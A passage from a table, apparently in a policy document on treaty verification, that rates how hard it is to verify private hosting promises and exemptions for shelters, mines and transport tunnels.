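| Private promises of hosting | Low | They need no construction or payment, and only a few officials may know. |
| Exemptions for shelters, mines and transport tunnels | Moderate | A visit can confirm the physical conditions, but a large country has too many of these sites for frequent visits. |
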